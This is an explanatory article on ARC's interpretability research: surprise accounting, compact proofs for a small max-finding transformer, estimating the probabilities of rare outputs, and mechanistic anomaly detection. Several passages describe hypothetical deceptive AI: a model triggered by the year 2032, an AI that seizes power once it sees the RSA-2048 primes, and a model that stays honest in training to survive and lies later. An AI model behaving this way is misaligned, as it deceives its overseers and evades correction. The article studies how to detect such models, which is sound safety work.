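This explanation counts as full understanding by ARC's definition, but another has lower total surprise. The gates in a pair don't have to be opposite. For example, (x OR y) OR (NOT x OR NOT y) is always TRUE, although both inner gates are ORs. Of the four ways to fill a pair of gates, only one can make the output FALSE: two ANDs, or two ORs if an odd number of NOTs lies between each gate and the final one. Noticing that a pair avoids this combination adds log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, bits of surprise instead of 1. For seven pairs, this reduces the total from 23 bits to about 18.9, and the explanation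 still guarantees that the output is TRUE.

Hilton allowed for something like this when he wrote that there was no further structure to exploit unless his construction was accidentally redundant. It was redundant in the sense that a constant output doesn't require one half to be the exact negation of the other. A match between surprise and optimisation is a good reason to stop searching, but it doesn't rule out an explanation with lower total surprise.

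Nobody knows exactly how many bits of optimisation training applied to a network, so ARC uses the number of bits needed to store the weights as an upper limit. An explanation that uses more bits than this can't be full understanding, but staying under the limit doesn't guarantee full understanding.

The 23-bit explanation is also a proof, since it rules out a FALSE output for every input. It can be a proof because the circuit's behaviour comes entirely from a simple pattern. A cryptographic hash function, by contrast, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find a pattern in the output. If the circuit computed one, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating the output as random. That assumption would be enough to explain why about half of the outputs begin with a 1. Proving the exact fraction might require running every input, and would remove very little surprise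 because a figure near one half was already expected.

### What the bits depend on

One reader asked why noticing the OR gate counts as only 1 bit of surprise. The figure assumes that the gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and it includes no bits for specifying which gate the observation is about. ARC replied that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. The example relies on a "reference class", a set of circuits that might have occurred instead, in which every gate is chosen this way and each NOT is equally likely to be present or absent.

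The score depends on the reference class. If each gate could also have been an XOR, which outputs TRUE when exactly one of its inputs is TRUE, the final OR would add 1.6 bits of surprise and each pair of opposite gates would add 2.2. The full explanation would then total about 31.8 bits instead of 23. The amount of optimisation would rise equally, from 24 bits to about 32.8. The explanation would therefore still satisfy the stopping rule, but only because both figures are measured against the same class. For a trained network, there is no obvious list of alternative networks to use as the reference class.

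ARC called this arbitrariness an obstacle to formalizing surprise accounting. It wants to allow explanations that combine several reference classes, and perhaps some that correspond to no precise set of probabilities. ARC said a forthcoming paper would explore the problem without resolving it. In that paper, Christiano and colleagues had the same difficulty with their accuracy condition. They thought its greatest limitation was perhaps the seemingly arbitrary choice of test problems, and they want a method that needs no such choice.

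It is also unclear what should count toward the surprise of the explanation itself. If only free parameters count, someone could copy out all 45 choices in Hilton's circuit and run the copy on every input. This would add 45 bits and leave no remaining surprise, so it would score better than the second and third explanations while offering no insight. Christiano and colleagues instead describe surprise accounting as a penalty for each computation in an argument, so 256 separate runs would incur a large penalty. The two versions can therefore rank the same explanations differently.

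Another reader noted the resemblance to minimum description length, a principle that favours the statistical model with the shortest combined description of the model and of the data encoded using it. ARC makes a similar comparison with the Bayesian information criterion, which scores a model on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for each parameter.

According to ARC, surprise accounting shares its basic idea with methods such as minimum description length but addresses a different problem. Those methods start with data and select a model. Here the data would be the 256 inputs, each paired with the output TRUE, and minimum description length would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. If the circuit had to use gates, it might be x₁ OR (NOT x₁). Surprise accounting starts with the original circuit, and the goal is to explain why that circuit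 always outputs TRUE, which replacing it with a simpler one wouldn't do.

The example also begins with a fact that anyone can check by running all 256 inputs. A third reader asked about claims such as "this model never does anything catastrophic", which nobody knows to be true. ARC suggested starting from a claim that sampling can support, for example that the model misbehaves on fewer than one in a million inputs. The next steps would be to find the explanation of that claim with the lowest total surprise, and then work out how likely misbehaviour is if the explanation is right. The circuit's 23-bit explanation is probably also the best explanation of the weaker fact that the output is TRUE at least 99% of the time, and it shows that the output is always TRUE.

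ARC also suggested explaining the model's average loss first, then adjusting the explanation to focus on rare inputs. Neither suggestion guarantees that the best explanation of ordinary behaviour will cover the rare failures.

Surprise accounting may also help with misleading arguments, such as one that adds up only the positive terms of a long sum. It would make a search for arguments favour short ones that explain the whole sum over long ones that calculate part of it, though Christiano and colleagues say that a misleading argument could still fool an estimator.

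A critic raised a broader objection in the discussion of ARC's research overview. The critic thought surprise accounting was useful for measuring explanations once a researcher has an interpretation of a system, but saw no argument that it would lead to better interpretations. In Hilton's example, the interpretation did come first, since he had built the patterns into the circuit before he scored them. ARC replied that this was probably the best critique of its agenda so far and did not claim to have fully rebutted it. It defended the search for a mathematical notion of explanation, rather than a story that people can follow, but was less committed to any particular version.

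### Training an explanation alongside the network

In 2024, ARC proposed finding explanations by having a computer minimise total surprise. ARC would start with a general form of explanation that has adjustable parameters, like the labels "same" and "different" on the pairs in the circuit. For a neural network, these might be the parameters of an activation model, a statistical description of the values that the network's neurons take. Gradient descent, the method also used to train the network, would adjust these parameters to reduce total surprise. ARC would then use the finished explanation to check whether the network has the desired properties.

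The explanation would have to develop alongside the network, because the structure may be hidden in a finished network. ARC notes that most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of rewriting a program so that nobody with feasible computing power can learn more from the code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone had scrambled a network's weights like this, studying them afterwards wouldn't reveal the structure. An observer who recorded the structure as it formed might still be able to explain the network, just as Hilton knew the structure of his circuit because he had built it.

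ARC's best guess in 2026 is that such structure should be described through compression. ARC draws on a measure called sophistication. An object's sophistication is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the object is a typical member. For example, the instruction "choose one half at random, negate it, and join the two with an OR" describes a set of 2²¹ circuits, and Hilton's circuit is a typical member. The instruction contains everything that matters about the output, and the 21 bits that pick out his circuit from the set are random detail.

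The 2024 plan lacked two parts from the start: a family of activation models rich enough to explain any behaviour, and a loss function that would lead training to a good explanation. Christiano and colleagues expected the loss function to reward both consistency between the models of successive layers and success in explaining the behaviour. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, published a year later, a former ARC researcher saw no good plan for constructing such a family and doubted that a suitable loss function was possible. ARC replied in 2026 that its plan had become much more concrete and no longer seemed to require deciding which behaviours most needed explaining.

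ARC has not reported training an explanation alongside any network to minimise total surprise. Hilton calculated the circuit's score by hand, and ARC later did the same for a trained network with ten parameters, counting roughly 40 bits. By January 2026, ARC was focusing less on full understanding than on matching sampling, which it generally considers easier.

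## A small transformer that finds the maximum: proof against heuristic estimate

Hilton designed his circuit to have a clean pattern. A trained network is more likely to have a rough pattern with small irregularities, which proofs and heuristic explanations handle differently. Researchers have written both for small transformers trained to find the largest number in a list. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), a project that ARC funded, presents the proofs. Gabriel Wu, a visiting researcher at ARC, wrote the heuristic explanation.

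### How the network finds the largest number

Transformers are the networks behind today's language models. This one is about as simple as possible, with one layer and one attention head, the component that combines information from different positions in the input. In the main experiments, the input is a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there are about 16.8 million possible lists.

The network represents each number as a vector of 32 values. The attention head gives every position a score that depends on the number there and on the last number in the list. It converts these scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average information from all the positions. The network then uses this average and the vector for the last number to calculate an output score for each of the 64 possible answers, and it chooses the answer with the highest score.

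Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, using fewer than 2.5% of the possible lists. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all lists.

They all work in much the same way. A position's attention score depends almost entirely on the size of the number there, and each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. In the list 12, 50, 31, 48, the number 50 gets about twelve times as much weight as 48, and 92% of the total. The head then copies, so a number with a large weight raises its own output score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only about one list in 8,000 has a maximum that small. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, accuracy changed by no more than about 0.01 percentage points.

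### Proofs of different lengths

This account of the mechanism is easy to follow, but we can't tell from it whether the network should be right 99% of the time or 80%. To get a figure, Gross and colleagues turned the account into proofs. Each proof consists of a program that takes the weights and returns a number, and a written argument that this number never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of a proof is roughly the amount of computation its program does. The researchers devised 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks.

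The longest proof is brute force, which runs the network on every list. The "cubic" proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens (here 64), uses the fact that the head takes a weighted average. For the list 12, 50, 31, 48, the program checks simpler lists that keep 50 as the maximum and 48 at the end, and fill the remaining places with 50s and copies of only one other number from the list. If the network is right on all of these, it must be right on the original. If it fails on any of them, the program counts the original as wrong, even though the network may get it right. The program also assumes the least favourable order.

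Proofs that use less computation cannot check every combination of three numbers. They group all numbers far enough below the maximum and assume that the most damaging one is present. If another number is too close to the maximum, they count the network's answer as wrong without checking it, which for one network happened on about 7% of lists.

| Proof | Operations, four numbers | Guaranteed accuracy, four numbers | Guaranteed accuracy, ten numbers |
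|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% | too long to run (sampling gives 99.88%) |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 91.4% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 67.4% |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest bound on attention scores | 2 million | 31.6% | 39.2% |

These are averages over the 151 networks of each kind. The bound that takes the least compute saves little at this size, but it would save more on larger networks.

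For lists of twenty numbers, the cubic proof guarantees at least 88.4% accuracy and takes under two minutes to compute, while brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times the computation that trained GPT-3. The shorter proofs also depend on understanding the mechanism. Among proofs of the same length, those that treat attention as depending only on a number's size give tighter bounds for networks where this is closer to true.

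### Why the bounds loosen

Part of the loss comes from bounding effects separately. Suppose two effects both depend on the last number in the list. One adds 10 to the correct answer's lead when that number is even and subtracts 10 when it is odd, and the other does the reverse, so they always cancel. A proof that takes the worst case of each has to allow for a drop of 20 in the lead, although no list could produce it. Gross and colleagues avoid some of this loss by moving the shared part of one effect into the other before bounding them. Without that step, the sub-cubic guarantee for four numbers falls from 70% to 35%.

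Errors do more damage when they multiply, and the network computes its attention scores by multiplying four matrices, or grids of numbers. The researchers removed the main patterns from each matrix, and what remained looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, this noise changes the gap between any two attention scores by at most 1.85. Raising an input number by 1 raises its score by about 7 on the same scale, so the noise is nearly harmless.

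Finding the figure of 1.85 requires multiplying out the leftover matrices, which a proof that uses less computation is supposed to avoid. If the program multiplies only some of them, the best bound it can prove is 5.67. If it works through them one at a time without multiplying any together, the bound is 97, equivalent to raising a number by about 14. If it uses only the overall size of each matrix, the bound is 2,732. The noise could then outweigh the difference between 0 and 63 several times over, so the proof would guarantee nothing.

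The figure of 2,732 is a bound on the gap between two scores. It comes from the sizes of the four leftovers, where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. These sizes are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10. The size of the leftovers' product can't exceed the product of their sizes, which is 1,932, and multiplying this by √2 gives the bound. The actual size of the leftovers' product is about 12. It would reach 1,932 only if the errors in each matrix lined up perfectly with those in the next.

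The presumption of independence gives a much more accurate estimate from the same four sizes. If the matrices are unrelated, each of the three multiplications should shrink the result by a factor of about √32, because the errors point in random directions among 32 dimensions. The estimate is 1,932 / (√32)³, or about 10.7, which is close to the true value. It would be far too low if the matrices lined up, and we can't rule this out from their sizes alone.

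Gaps like the one between 1.85 and 2,732 are why ARC considers proof unworkable for large networks. The four matrices are just one part of a one-layer network, and small errors can combine across the many layers of a large model. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why random errors don't build up across layers, and they suggest replacing worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees about typical cases. Their results show that the problem is serious, but it may be soluble, since better methods reduced the bound from 2,732 to 5.67 for the same noise.

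### Wu's heuristic estimate

Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, follows roughly the same route as the cubic proof but estimates the errors instead of bounding them. The network has the same design as those in the proofs and takes ten numbers. Wu considers only lists without repeats and measures "soft accuracy", the average probability the network assigns to the right answer. The figures are therefore not exactly comparable with those for the proofs.

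The estimator takes each possible maximum in turn. If the maximum is 50, for example, the weights determine the attention score of 50 and the range of scores that smaller numbers can have, for each possible last number. The estimator sorts each range of scores into ten equal groups, from lowest to highest, and keeps only the average of each group. To combine two quantities, it combines every pair of their values, sorts the 100 results and reduces them to ten averages in the same way. This treats the two quantities as independent.

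Up to this point the calculation is exact, apart from the rounding into tenths. The estimator then makes several assumptions that are not quite true:

- When it converts attention scores into weights, it treats the scores at different positions as unrelated. In fact, if 49 appears in one position, it can't appear in another.
- When it calculates the output scores, it treats the weight on a number as unrelated to what the head copies from it, although larger numbers get more weight. It also treats the contribution of the maximum as unrelated to that of the other numbers, although a larger weight on one leaves less for the others.
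- When it converts output scores into a probability for the right answer, it treats the scores of different answers as unrelated.

Finally, the estimator averages the results for all possible maximums according to how often each one occurs. The whole process takes about three seconds.

The heuristic estimate of the trained network's soft accuracy is 99.992%, and the true value is 99.990%. The cubic proof guarantees an ordinary accuracy of at least 91.4% on lists of ten numbers, where the true accuracy is about 99.9%. The heuristic estimate is much closer, but this is an easy test, because guessing 100% would be off by only 0.01 percentage points. It also understates the probability the network gives to wrong answers by about a fifth.

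Wu therefore also tried a harder test, adding random noise to every parameter to create 100 damaged versions of the network. The estimates followed the accuracies measured by sampling 10,000 lists for each version, but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Wu did not adjust the method to improve these results, but using more than the chosen ten values per range consistently lowers the estimate.

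Unlike a proof, the heuristic explanation comes with no guarantee. A proved bound can't overstate the accuracy, but Wu's estimates usually do, and overstating it is the more dangerous error for anyone deciding whether to trust a network. Wu (2025) says in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* that such estimates won't be exact and often have no provable limit on their error.

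The comparison also doesn't test the worst problem for proofs, because Wu's estimator multiplies out the network's matrices in full, as the cubic proof does, and so doesn't have to estimate how the noise in them combines. The estimator works for one simple task that people already understood. Wu decided by hand which quantities to track and where to assume independence, and strongly suspected that the explanation was too surprising, in the sense of surprise accounting, to count as full understanding.

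### Later work on compact proofs

The network for finding the maximum has no multilayer perceptron (MLP), the block of neurons that accompanies attention in an ordinary transformer. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a transformer that has one. This transformer adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 59, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers knew the MLP's inputs and outputs but had not explained how it computed one from the other.

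Yip and colleagues found that it approximates an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle, and the total area gives the output score for a possible answer. Trying every input shows that the approximation is off by 3% to 5%. The best error bounds they could prove without trying every input range from 48% to 70%. Any bound below 100% shows that the explanation has captured something, but these bounds are more than ten times the actual error. The proof assumes that the curve is as steep as possible everywhere, and it can't account for errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancelling.

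Proofs have been more successful as a test of competing explanations. Two research teams had given different accounts of how small networks learn to combine permutations (rearrangements of a set of objects). In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wilson Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) could not get a useful accuracy bound from either account. They found structure that both teams had missed and used it to write a proof that runs three times faster than brute force. For permutations of five objects, the proof guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained.

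Gross disagrees with ARC about the prospects for proofs about larger networks. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, he said he had not yet met a fundamental obstacle to scaling proofs up. But he also said that his project began as an attempt to get proofs and became a way of measuring explanations, because proofs are so hard to get.

Gross proposes training the network further to shrink noise that does nothing until it is small enough to bound. Noise from circuits that do useful work elsewhere is harder to deal with, because removing it would damage the network. Gross compares this to choosing random directions in a space with many dimensions. Almost all will be nearly at right angles to each other, but confirming this means checking every pair. Choosing the directions by a rule would make it possible to prove how much they overlap. Both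 remedies change the network to suit the proof, whereas a heuristic explanation has to work with the network as it is.

Gross was also working on a way to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one from a crosscoder, a separately trained tool that describes what is happening in all of a network's layers as a combination of a few active "features". The proof starts from the performance that the crosscoder's description implies and then bounds how far the real network could depart from it. At each layer,

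new error bound = (largest amplification × previous error bound) + error added at this layer.

If each layer could triple the error it receives and then add 1 to it, the bound would be 40 after four layers and about 30,000 after ten.

The added error comes partly from features that interact within the same neuron. The researchers tested the method on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. In a standard crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts on average for about 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. Training the crosscoder to reduce interactions raised this share to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy, and to 80% with a 20% increase in the crosscoder's error.

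That was enough for meaningful bounds on individual MLP layers but not on the whole model. *Interactions between crosscoder features* therefore offers a way to automate compact proofs in principle, but concludes that its current method can't be applied directly to frontier models. It suggests dividing the error differently or grouping similar inputs, and predicts that tighter bounds will generally require longer proofs.

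## Rare outputs and unfamiliar mechanisms: two uses for an explanation

The proofs and estimates for the maximum-finding network concern its average accuracy, which sampling can measure with much less effort. ARC wants explanations mainly for two tasks that sampling does badly. Low probability estimation means estimating how often a network does something too rare to appear in a feasible number of runs. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging inputs where an unfamiliar mechanism produced a familiar-looking output. Researchers have tested methods for the first task on small language models. ARC has mostly studied the second through a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault.

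### Rare tokens in small language models

Sampling needs around 1/p runs to see an event of probability p even once, and about a hundred times as many to estimate p to within 10%.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, looked for ways around this in three small transformers with one, two and four layers. A language model takes a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. These models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and were trained on web pages and computer code. Wu and Hilton always took the highest-scoring token as the output and asked how often it would be a particular target token.

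They defined eight input distributions, each of which generates a string of 21 to 34 tokens, with every random token independent of the others. One generates hexadecimal characters, and another generates English words at their usual frequencies but in no sensible order. A third starts with "He screamed" or "She screamed", followed by random capitals and punctuation. The most structured follows a pattern such as "A for American R for Return C for crack", then ends with a random letter and the word "for", so the natural next token is a word that starts with that letter.

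To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method was limited to roughly 65,000 (2¹⁶) runs, too few to see most of the targets even once. The measured probabilities are rough for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its count could easily be off by half.

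Two of the four methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare event more common and then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose a model outputs the target only when the input contains a certain word, which appears in one input in a million. The tester puts the word into half of the inputs. The word is now 500,000 times as common, so each success counts as only 1/500,000 of a success. A hundred runs give about 50 successes, so the estimate is about one in a million, which matches the true rate.

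In a real model, the tester first has to find out which inputs to favour. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) uses the model's gradients, which show roughly how much each possible token at each position would raise the target's score. It then samples the helpful tokens more often. Because it treats each position separately, it misses combinations, such as when the target scores highly only if the last two tokens match.

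Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) can find such combinations. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score. Wu and Hilton adapted it from a program that searches for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Both methods have to find actual inputs that produce the target, and their estimate is zero if they find none.

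The other two methods use what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, which doesn't need any such input. The one based on ARC's ideas is Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD). It works on the list of 512 numbers from which the model's last step calculates all the token scores:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the 512 numbers each time.
2. Split each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the runs. One part lies along a single direction, chosen because a small move that way is enough to make the target win. The other part is everything else.
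3. Apply the presumption of independence. If the two parts are unrelated, any first part could have occurred with any second part, so the 65,536 records give about 4.3 billion combinations.
4. Calculate the fraction of these combinations that would make the model output the target. Sorting the first parts makes it possible to count them without going through every pair.

The recombination helps only if both parts contribute to the rare output. Suppose the target has probability 10⁻⁸ and both parts follow normal distributions. If they contribute equally, about 10,000 runs are enough to get an estimate above zero. If the target depends on an extreme value of one part alone, QLD needs 100 million runs, the same as naive sampling, because recombining the samples can't produce a value that never occurred in them.

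The fourth method, Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), is a simple baseline. It records how far the target's score falls short of the highest score on each run, treats the shortfalls as normally distributed, and uses the tail of that distribution to estimate how often the shortfall would be zero.

### Importance sampling did better

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q against the true probability p with the formula

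p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An exact estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. An estimate of zero would score infinity. To avoid this, they fitted a correction curve to each method's estimates before scoring them, using the true probabilities of the other target tokens. Naive sampling would return zero for almost every target, so they represented it by the best constant guess. These are the average losses over the eight distributions:

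| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess (naive sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both activation-extrapolation methods beat naive sampling on average, though GLD only barely, and both did worse than importance sampling at every model size. QLD had the lowest loss in only one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, the one-layer model with Spanish tokens. Its advantage over a constant guess shrank from 0.80 in the one-layer model to 0.46 in the four-layer model, whereas MHIS did best on the largest model.

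When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more runs, its estimates improved and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. More runs would eventually remove any error from an uneven split between the two parts, so they concluded that the remaining error came from assuming the parts are independent, when they are only uncorrelated.

The former ARC researcher Matolcsi, who contributed theoretical ideas to the project, discusses the result in *Low probability estimation*, a post with the same title as Hilton's talk. He likes the paper but says that "it ultimately presents a negative result for our methods". That is a fair reading of the scores, but QLD is a crude stand-in for a heuristic explanation, because it gets the distribution of activations by running the model and deduces only the last step from the weights. The experiment is therefore evidence against one independence assumption, and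 it doesn't show how well an estimate deduced from all the weights would do. Nobody had such an estimate for a language model. ARC has since demonstrated low probability estimation by deduction alone, but on wide random networks rather than trained ones.

Wu and Hilton still prefer activation extrapolation in the long run, for two reasons. The first is that it can give an estimate even when examples are too hard to find. If a model calculates a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen 256-bit output, so importance sampling would estimate the probability as zero. Treating the output as random gives the sensible answer, 2⁻²⁵⁶.

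The second reason concerns ARC's plan to train a model further to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to finding inputs that cause the output and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. Training against an estimate that doesn't rely on finding such inputs could reduce failures that adversarial training misses.

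The experiment also studied single-token outputs, which are far from the failures that matter. Developers could block a dangerous token, whereas a harmful plan would unfold over many outputs and actions. Wu and Hilton suggest using a second model to define vaguer behaviour as a formal event. For example, "the model writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4 ends its answer with "yes" when asked whether the code has bugs.

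In a follow-up two years later, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and distributions but objected to the correction curve, because fitting it requires the true probabilities, which nobody would have for a real rare failure. They replaced the scoring formula with one that stays finite when an estimate is zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. Without the correction, the importance-sampling methods often returned zero for the rarest targets. QLD never did, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

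Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that reaches the rare event in stages. It starts with a population of activations and keeps those that bring the target closest to being the model's top output. It replaces the rest with altered copies of the survivors, and repeats this until the target is the top output. If a tenth of the population survives each of eight rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁸. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method had the lowest loss on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate.

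Importance sampling's lead in 2024 therefore depended partly on information that a real tester would lack. QLD's independence assumption still makes its estimates too high, though. The new method has a similar weakness because it draws its altered copies from a fitted distribution that treats the 512 rescaled coordinates as independent, which sometimes led to severe underestimates for hexadecimal strings.

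Other researchers have studied whole replies instead of single tokens. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026), who estimate how often a model would give a harmful answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Their method, also a form of importance sampling, alters the model's activations to make harmful answers more common and then corrects for the change. Jones and colleagues (2025) instead take a small set of test questions and use the statistics of extreme values to forecast how the risk grows when a model answers many more. Neither method explains why the model gives harmful answers.

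### Estimates lost in the noise

Even a perfect estimator needs an input distribution that includes the inputs that cause trouble. Hilton's talk, also called *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who knew about this trigger could put signs of that year into their inputs and see how the model behaved. For triggers that nobody has thought of, Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input some probability, however small, and then estimating the probability of catastrophe. The definition of catastrophe would have to be strict enough that a harmless model could never meet it by accident.

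In *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, a critique that ARC recommends, Matolcsi doubts that this can work. He distinguishes between using the estimate as a forecast and using it as a training signal.

A forecast has to apply to the inputs people will actually send, so it depends on how often rare features occur together in those inputs. This is a fact about the world that the model's weights may not record. ARC answers that an estimate needs to reflect only the correlations the model has learned. Matolcsi considers this reasonable but thinks it leaves the forecasts with little practical use, because he expects that in most cases a model contains no information about how often users will happen to trigger some odd misbehaviour.

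The estimated probability of catastrophe could serve as a training signal without matching any real frequency. An attacker would propose input distributions on which the estimate is high, and developers would train the model to lower it. Matolcsi finds this promising and would like to see people try it with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind. But he expects it to be very hard to describe a distribution in which every sample is a realistic input, let alone one on which the model might misbehave for reasons nobody has yet identified. The estimate would also have to stay accurate during training. Otherwise, training might lower the estimate without reducing the danger.

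One of his examples, which he credits to Christiano, involves RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody knows the primes, and finding them is far beyond present computers. Suppose an AI behaves well until it sees the primes, which it can check instantly by multiplying, and then tries to seize power. One day somebody will have enough computing power to find them, and the AI will act.

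Testers can't put the primes into their inputs because they don't know them. If they insert random numbers of the right length, the chance of hitting one of the two primes is around 10⁻³⁰⁸. An excellent estimator might correctly report a probability of catastrophe of that size, but training on it would achieve nothing. Even a tiny error elsewhere in the estimate would be far larger, so the signal would be, in Matolcsi's phrase, "lost in the noise". This problem differs from QLD's because a better explanation wouldn't make the number larger. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts the objection and thinks it will need a more sophisticated version of the method, but has not proposed one.

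Matolcsi is even more worried that good estimates may be impossible in ordinary cases. Suppose we prompt ChatGPT with ten random words from an English dictionary and want to estimate the probability that its reply is at least 100 words long and ends with "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and he can't see how anyone would add up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, the answer also depends on what it finds.

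ARC usually responds that it only needs to know such probabilities as well as the model does. Matolcsi spent more than a year at ARC and says he never worked out what this means. If it refers to a scheming model's own estimate of how likely its trigger is, ARC would have to extract that one belief from the model when it makes its plans. He doesn't see how tracking probabilities through a distribution of inputs would help.

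### The diamond in the vault

Mechanistic anomaly detection checks inputs one at a time, so it doesn't need to estimate a trigger's probability in advance. If somebody found the factors of RSA-2048 and showed them to the AI, the detector would only have to detect unusual activity inside the model at that moment. Filan describes the question as whether we can detect bad behaviour without knowing exactly what it looks like.

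Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets out the original proposal. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to report information it holds internally. In its example, a diamond sits in a vault watched by several cameras, and an AI is very good at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. The AI may predict identical images whether the diamond will still be there or someone will have tampered with the cameras or left a fake in its place, and the diamond's owner wants to tell these cases apart.

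The first of the proposal's three steps is to collect many cases in which the AI predicts that the diamond will appear on camera and the diamond really does stay in the vault. The second is to explain these predictions from the AI's weights. There is plenty to explain, because the predicted images agree across millions of pixels, from several angles and over time. The explanation has to show how the weights produce this pattern, so it isn't enough to say that the AI makes such predictions because its training rewarded accuracy. If the AI simulates physics, for example, the images stay the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

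The third step is to test whether the same explanation covers a new case in which the AI predicts that the diamond will appear. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video. The usual explanation fails, because the atoms in front of the camera did not stay where they were. The images match only because the robber made a copy that would reflect light in the same way.

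Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas this method looks for unusual processing. The network might process a strange input with its normal mechanisms, while an ordinary-looking input might trigger unusual ones. ARC hopes that the same test would expose a deceptive model. During training, such a model's strategy for survival is to answer honestly, so its answers vary only with its beliefs about the world. When it later starts to lie, its answers also vary with its strategy, and the detector might pick up the difference.

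### False alarms

A real network will probably have many mechanisms that lead it to predict a safe diamond, and nobody will have labelled them as good or bad. ARC suggests choosing a small fraction ε and preparing the training cases so carefully that bad mechanisms account for less than ε of them. Any set of mechanisms that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the safe-looking cases might then be the complete set of good ones. The detector raises an alarm if at least one such set fails to explain the new case.

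Suppose that ε is 1%. In 95% of the training cases nobody tries to steal the diamond, in 4.5% the lock stops the thief, and in 0.5% a guard dog does. The first two mechanisms account for 99.5% of cases, so they might be the only good ones. When the dog next stops a thief, the detector raises an alarm, just as it would for tampering. Reducing ε to 0.1% would prevent this false alarm, but the owner would have to be sure that tampering explains fewer than one case in a thousand.

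In ARC's extreme version, ε is one in a billion and the AI has a billion equally important mechanisms for predicting that objects stay where they are. Each mechanism accounts for one case in a billion, so the detector can't distinguish any of them from tampering and could flag every ordinary case. ARC calls such failures mild and manageable. It suggests using a smaller ε, or having the AI propose plans that rely on the usual mixture of mechanisms. But if large models depend on vast numbers of small mechanisms, as the long-tail problem suggests, a small enough ε may require a cleaner set of training cases than anyone can collect.

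ARC considers false alarms in new situations more serious. Suppose the training cases include no attempted robberies, and the AI later stops a robber with a clever defence. The diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in training, so the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering. Having people check every unfamiliar case may be enough if the only concern is deception, but if the owner wants the AI to invent new defences, the detector would block them.

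A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. If nobody comes, or if the defence works, the camera and the plate both look normal because the diamond is there. A robber who wants to hide a theft has to fool each sensor separately. ARC's idea was to trace the two readings to their nearest common cause, and to accept a new mechanism if it acts through that cause. Whether this works depends on unsettled details of the explanations, so ARC set the idea aside.

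Matolcsi (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, argues that the problem is deeper, using the example of a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond and an AI that shoots them down with its own swarm. He finds it hard to believe that any definition of "the usual reason" would include this and exclude tampering with a camera. His former colleagues agreed that this outlandish case would cause a false alarm, but expected such cases to be rare. Matolcsi expects an alarm whenever a robber brings a slightly different drill. He adds that the disagreement may not be meaningful, because nobody has an algorithm whose alarms they could count.

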